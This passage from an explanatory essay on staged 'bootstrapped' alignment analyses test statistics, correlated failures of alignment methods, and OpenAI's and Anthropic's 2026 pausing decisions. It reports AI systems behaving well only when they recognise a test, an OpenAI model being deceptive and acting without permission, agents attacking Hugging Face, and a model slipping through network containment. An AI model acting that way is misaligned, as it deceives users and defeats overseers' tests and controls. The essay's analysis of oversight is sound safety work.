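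| Assumption | Evidence for it | What would show it is false |
|---|---|---|
| The tests resemble real requests | A comparison with last month's requests | Customers often ask for something that no test covers |
| The agent can't tell a test from real use | It behaves the same in more realistic tests | Its behaviour gets worse as the tests get more realistic |
| The monitor notices wrongful refunds | It caught 95 of 100 that people planted | It catches fewer after the agent's next upgrade |
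| People can reverse a mistake | A practice run recovered the money | Customers withdraw the money before anyone acts |

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a system passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)^3000. This chance falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.1%.

If a system passes 3,000 tests without a failure, the approver can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 0.1%, meaning that a system with a higher rate would pass them all less than one time in 20. For n clean tests, the limit is roughly 3/n. At a million uses a day, a rate of 0.1% still means 1,000 failures a day. To show with the same confidence that there would be fewer than one failure a day, the testers would need about 3 million clean tests.

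They also have to choose the number of tests beforehand. If they keep testing, a system that fails 0.1% of the time will eventually pass 3,000 tests in a row, after about 19,000 tests on average. With one failure in 3,000 tests, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 0.16%. If the developers repair the fault, they need to test the changed system again with new questions.

The tests may be less independent than they look. Suppose the testers wrote 30 scenarios and reworded each one 100 times. If the system treats every version of a scenario alike, they have really run 30 tests, and the limit is about 10%. In less extreme cases, the effective number of tests is

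n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of versions of each scenario and ρ measures how similarly the system behaves across them, from 0 to 1. With ρ = 0.1, the 3,000 tests count as about 275, and the limit is about 1.1%.

Even a correct limit applies only to situations like those tested. Suppose 10% of the agent's uses involve its new refund power, and it fails in 5% of those. At a million uses a day, it would fail 5,000 times a day even if it handled every familiar request perfectly, and more tests of familiar requests wouldn't reveal these failures.

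A system that recognises tests causes a worse problem, because it may behave well only when it thinks people are checking. Suppose a system fails in 1% of real uses but never fails a test that it recognises:

| Share of tests it recognises | Failure rate in tests | Chance of passing all 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | Almost zero |
| 90% | 0.1% | 5% |
| 95% | 0.05% | 22% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 74% |

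In every row, the system would fail 10,000 times a day if it were used a million times a day. Nobody can correct for this without knowing how many tests the system recognises, and it may not say when it suspects it is being tested.

One response is to release the system gradually. If it handles 1,000 real requests a day and people review each one, three days without a failure support the same limit on the failure rate as 3,000 clean tests, and the requests are real rather than imagined. At this scale, a failure rate of 0.1% would cause about one failure a day. The approver could then allow ten times as many uses and repeat the review. However, collecting 3 million clean uses at 10,000 a day would take 300 days. The approach also works only for mistakes that people can reverse, and it wouldn't expose a system that behaves well until it has a larger opportunity. For irreversible harms, the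 approver has to rely more on limiting what the system can reach.

### Whether several checks count as several

Passing several different checks should reassure an approver little more than passing one if the checks share the same blind spots. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask how far alignment methods share weaknesses. Ten layers of protection that each fail 10% of the time will all fail together once in 10 billion cases if their failures are independent, but in 10% of cases if the failures always coincide. A 1% chance of a condition that defeats all ten would keep the risk of total failure at 1% or more, a hundred million times the risk with independent failures.

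Dung and Mai went through seven alignment methods and judged whether each could fail under seven conditions. Their judgments for five of the methods and six of the conditions were:

| | Sudden gains in ability | Deception early in training | AI systems collude | Narrow training causes broad misalignment | Judging work is as hard as doing it | Alignment training generalises badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
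| Human feedback | Can fail | Can fail | Holds | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail |
| AI feedback | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail |
| Weak-to-strong supervision | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail |
| Debate | Can fail | Holds | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail |
| Representation engineering | Holds | Can fail | Holds | Holds | Holds | Can fail |

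In representation engineering, developers find a model's internal pattern for a concept such as honesty and strengthen or weaken it. This complements debate well because only one condition in the table, bad generalisation, could defeat both. Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong supervision need the fewest resources, but they share nearly all their weaknesses, so combining them gives much less protection than three methods with different weaknesses would give.

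These are judgments rather than measurements, and Dung and Mai call them exploratory. They treat iterated amplification inconsistently, rating it safe from deception and collusion in their table but writing in the text that it may be prone to both. They also leave safety tests out of the analysis, but an approver can still ask whether tests would fail together. Three sets of behaviour tests could all fail if the system recognises when it is being tested, so they count as roughly one check against that danger. Inspecting the system's internals might still work, unless the inspector is a copy of the system with the same fault. Limiting the system's access works whether or not it recognises tests, until it finds a gap in the limits.

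### How OpenAI decided in 2026

Before 2026, leading developers had written rules about when to stop. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the policies it compared set conditions for halting development and deployment. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development once a model reaches a "Critical" level of dangerous capability, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model.

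OpenAI had to apply such rules in the summer of 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), its statement of 18 August, gives two reasons for slowing down. OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, and an upcoming model, Astra, showed early signs of reaching the Critical level in cybersecurity. The company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to deploy, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It also held back its largest planned training run until smaller runs had given more evidence of alignment.

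Help Net Security also describes a stopping rule that other approvers could copy. When an alert suggests that a model has probably crossed an important security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity, even if the investigation is inconclusive.

On 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026), OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* and IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* list some of the proposed rules:

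- Several senior managers review each safety case, and any of them can veto the run.
- Developers measure how often models recognise tests, and block a run if the figure passes a set threshold.
- A run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.
- Developers keep records of what agents do in a form that nobody can alter.
- They can trace where they used a misaligned model's output, for example to train or grade another model.

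The last rule is especially important for bootstrapping because faults can pass between related models through data that looks harmless. The vetoes help less if all the managers rely on the same briefing. The company also writes and judges its own safety case. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment.

OpenAI shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, the same week. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the Wall Street Journal's interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and wasn't always honest with users about what it had done. It also continued with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

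Internal tests led OpenAI to withhold a model it had planned to sell. However, Sam Altman, its chief executive, described the decision as fairly normal because the model wouldn't have been good for users. It was a weaker test of restraint than a profitable model with a hidden fault would have been. OpenAI hopes to train new versions from the same base model. Whoever approves one should ask whether the developers have found the cause of the deception, because retraining until a version passes can select for faults that the tests miss.

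By 18 November, OpenAI had begun using safety cases. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. During research, the company relies mainly on containment and monitoring, and trains frontier models without live internet access. As a model gains wider access, containment weakens and the company relies more on the model's alignment, so the evidence of alignment has to be strongest at that point.

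In *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), OpenAI proposed requiring developers to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor the model reliably. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the idea to an essay from eight days earlier by Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist.

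OpenAI suggests defining the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives each correct token a probability of p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

A model that gives two correct tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction. But new tools, memories or permissions can make an agent far more dangerous without changing its underlying model's perplexity. OpenAI would use other evaluations alongside perplexity, and those would have to catch this kind of step.

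### How Anthropic's commitments changed

Anthropic publishes a constitution that describes the values and behaviour it wants from its model Claude. Nottingham asked Claude to pick out the passages about bootstrapping, and one states Anthropic's aim to "give Claude more autonomy as trust increases". This is a sensible principle for capability steps, but an approver still has to decide what would justify more trust. The passages also describe Anthropic collecting feedback on the constitution from Claude models. If a faulty model helps write the standard for its successors, they might meet it and still have the same fault.

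Anthropic's rules about stopping have become less firm. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, it promised to define each level of safeguards before its models reached the level below. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025) reports that it released Claude Opus 4 under the third level before it had fully defined the fourth. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the rule and that it had defined capability thresholds for the fourth level. Anthropic hadn't published the detailed warning-sign tests it had originally promised.

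In February 2026, the company rewrote the policy again and dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor. The reasoning is that pausing alone might only let a less careful developer take the lead. But the new policy doesn't require a pause in a close race, which is when a company is most tempted to overlook a warning.

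Yet Anthropic later slowed down. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers had to slow the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. In November, the company delayed the start of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, to January. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work* (Mathur, 2026) reports that no incident prompted the delay. The delay is better evidence of restraint than a promise would be, but it doesn't commit the company to delaying again.

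According to Mathur, Amodei proposes a law that would require companies to assess the risks before they train a frontier model or use one internally, give outside evaluators access much like an employee's, and let regulators block training as well as release. An approver inside the company would then no longer have the only veto.

### Whether an organisation can stop

Raemon, who works for the organisation behind LessWrong, sets the technical questions aside in *“Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment” is organizationally hard* (2023). The plan works only if stopping indefinitely is a real option at every step, and he gives several reasons why it often won't be:

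- Employees who don't believe in the danger find safety procedures annoying and look for ways around them.
- Warning signs are subtle, and people are slow to notice anything that would force them to abandon a major plan.
- Managers have to find work for idle teams, who may worry about their jobs or carry on making the system more capable.
- Researchers who disagree with a pause can take their ideas to a less careful company.

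Raemon compares AI companies with hospitals and biology laboratories. A group of five hospitals in Iowa reported a large fall in serious accidents, but only after about eight years of work on management and culture, and mistakes in hospitals are usually obvious. A former laboratory worker told him that staff did as little for safety as they could get away with, while managers argued for the least demanding safety category.

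A more specific example comes from a commenter on Raemon's post, whose wife worked with the COVID virus in a laboratory that required a month of safety training and an exam. Her colleagues still put off replacing filters and batteries in their protective suits, and worked through the night without proper sleep. The commenter thought that people relax after a long time without an accident. The comments also include a summary of *Managing the Unexpected*, a book about organisations that work reliably in dangerous conditions. One of its examples of failure is the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. NASA had a category for familiar faults, and people played down the damage to the shuttle as a routine problem with its tiles. An approver should therefore be wary when someone calls a test failure a known issue.

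The best reply is that companies have now shown they can stop, at least briefly. OpenAI halted the training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days in September, after one of them got limited internet access through a gap in its network restrictions. Automatic pauses also reduce the need for someone to make an unpopular decision. But these pauses lasted only days or weeks, and Raemon asks whether a company could stop without knowing when it would restart. His objection also applies to other ways of building powerful AI, since any careful plan needs an organisation that can stop.

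### Dickens's objections

Michael Dickens argues in *Alignment Bootstrapping Is Dangerous* (2025) that one can reject the whole plan without knowing which step will fail. In his view, companies that say they will use AI to solve alignment are admitting that they can't solve it themselves. He finds it unacceptable to rely on a method nobody has ever used for a problem of unknown difficulty, since failure could be catastrophic.

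This is a good reason to demand strong evidence at each step. But every method of aligning a system more capable than people would be new, and a staged approach at least lets people test parts of it while they can still recover from mistakes. *Can we safely automate alignment research* builds on Joe Carlsmith's earlier argument that people should try extremely hard to use AI labour on the alignment problem. The alternatives may also be worse. Worley disliked bootstrapping but saw no other realistic option, and Amodei argues that if careful developers stayed out, authoritarian governments might end up with the most powerful AI.

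Dickens accepts part of this. In a discussion of *Why would AI companies use human level AI to do alignment*, a commenter who appears to be Dickens agrees that if one company slows down, a competitor with a worse plan may overtake it. He would prefer a coordinated global slowdown, which wouldn't have this effect. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether such a slowdown is possible.

Whether a company should take a risky step can depend on how likely a rival is to take it anyway. Suppose the step has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, but a 10% chance if a careless rival takes it instead. If the rival is 60% likely to go ahead after the company refuses, refusing carries a 6% risk, so approving looks better. If the rival is only 40% likely to go ahead, perhaps because the refusal makes an agreement easier, the risk of refusing falls to 4%. Nobody knows how likely the rival is to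 go ahead, and a company that wants to proceed has a reason to overestimate it. Mowshowitz adds in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company that joins the race to set a good example also pushes the others to go faster.

Dickens also doubts that companies would use the time they gained for alignment research. Most of their human researchers work on making AI more capable, so he expects companies to assign most of their AI researchers to the same work. One reply is that even 5% of the effort might be enough, because the AI systems doing alignment research would improve too. In the same discussion, he agreed that this was possible but thought it unlikely. If total effort grows tenfold, both kinds of research grow tenfold, so alignment keeps pace only if its difficulty doesn't grow faster than capabilities improve.

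Anthropic has since moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work, and is moving more than 100 others. These moves are evidence against the strongest form of Dickens's prediction, but they don't show how the company divides its computing power or its AI labour. Whoever approves the next step can set that division as a condition, for example by requiring the new system to spend half its research time on alignment until the next review.

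### Sudden gains in ability

Nate Soares has argued that an AI system may suddenly become capable in situations far outside its training without remaining aligned in them. He compares this to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, and their intelligence also proved useful for things their ancestors never did, such as travelling to the moon. But people didn't acquire the goal of leaving as many descendants as possible, and many use contraception. One reason to expect the same of AI is that experience corrects mistaken beliefs more reliably than bad goals. An engineer who misunderstands physics may design a bridge that falls down, but a system with the wrong goal can achieve it without any similar failure to reveal the mistake.

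A sudden gain in capability would undermine most of the evidence in this section, because earlier tests would have measured a much weaker system. The overseer might also be too far behind to judge the new system. Dung and Mai list this as a central weakness of weak-to-strong supervision, which relies on each generation giving its successor useful feedback.

Developers can reduce the danger by testing during training as well as after it. If they test a saved copy every day, they would run about seven tests during a change that takes a week, but a change that takes six hours could be over before the next test. Running smaller versions first, as OpenAI did in August, gives some warning, though an ability may appear only in the largest run. Containment doesn't depend on the system's values, but the September incident showed that a model in training can find a gap in it.

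Staged growth is better here than building a powerful system in one large step, which would involve the same sudden gain with fewer tests beforehand. The only way to avoid the problem entirely is not to build the system. GPT-6.1 Astra is a mild example of what Soares fears, because it turned out less honest than its predecessor. OpenAI's ordinary tests caught this, but a regression that people can measure before release is much easier to deal with than a sudden change during a training run.
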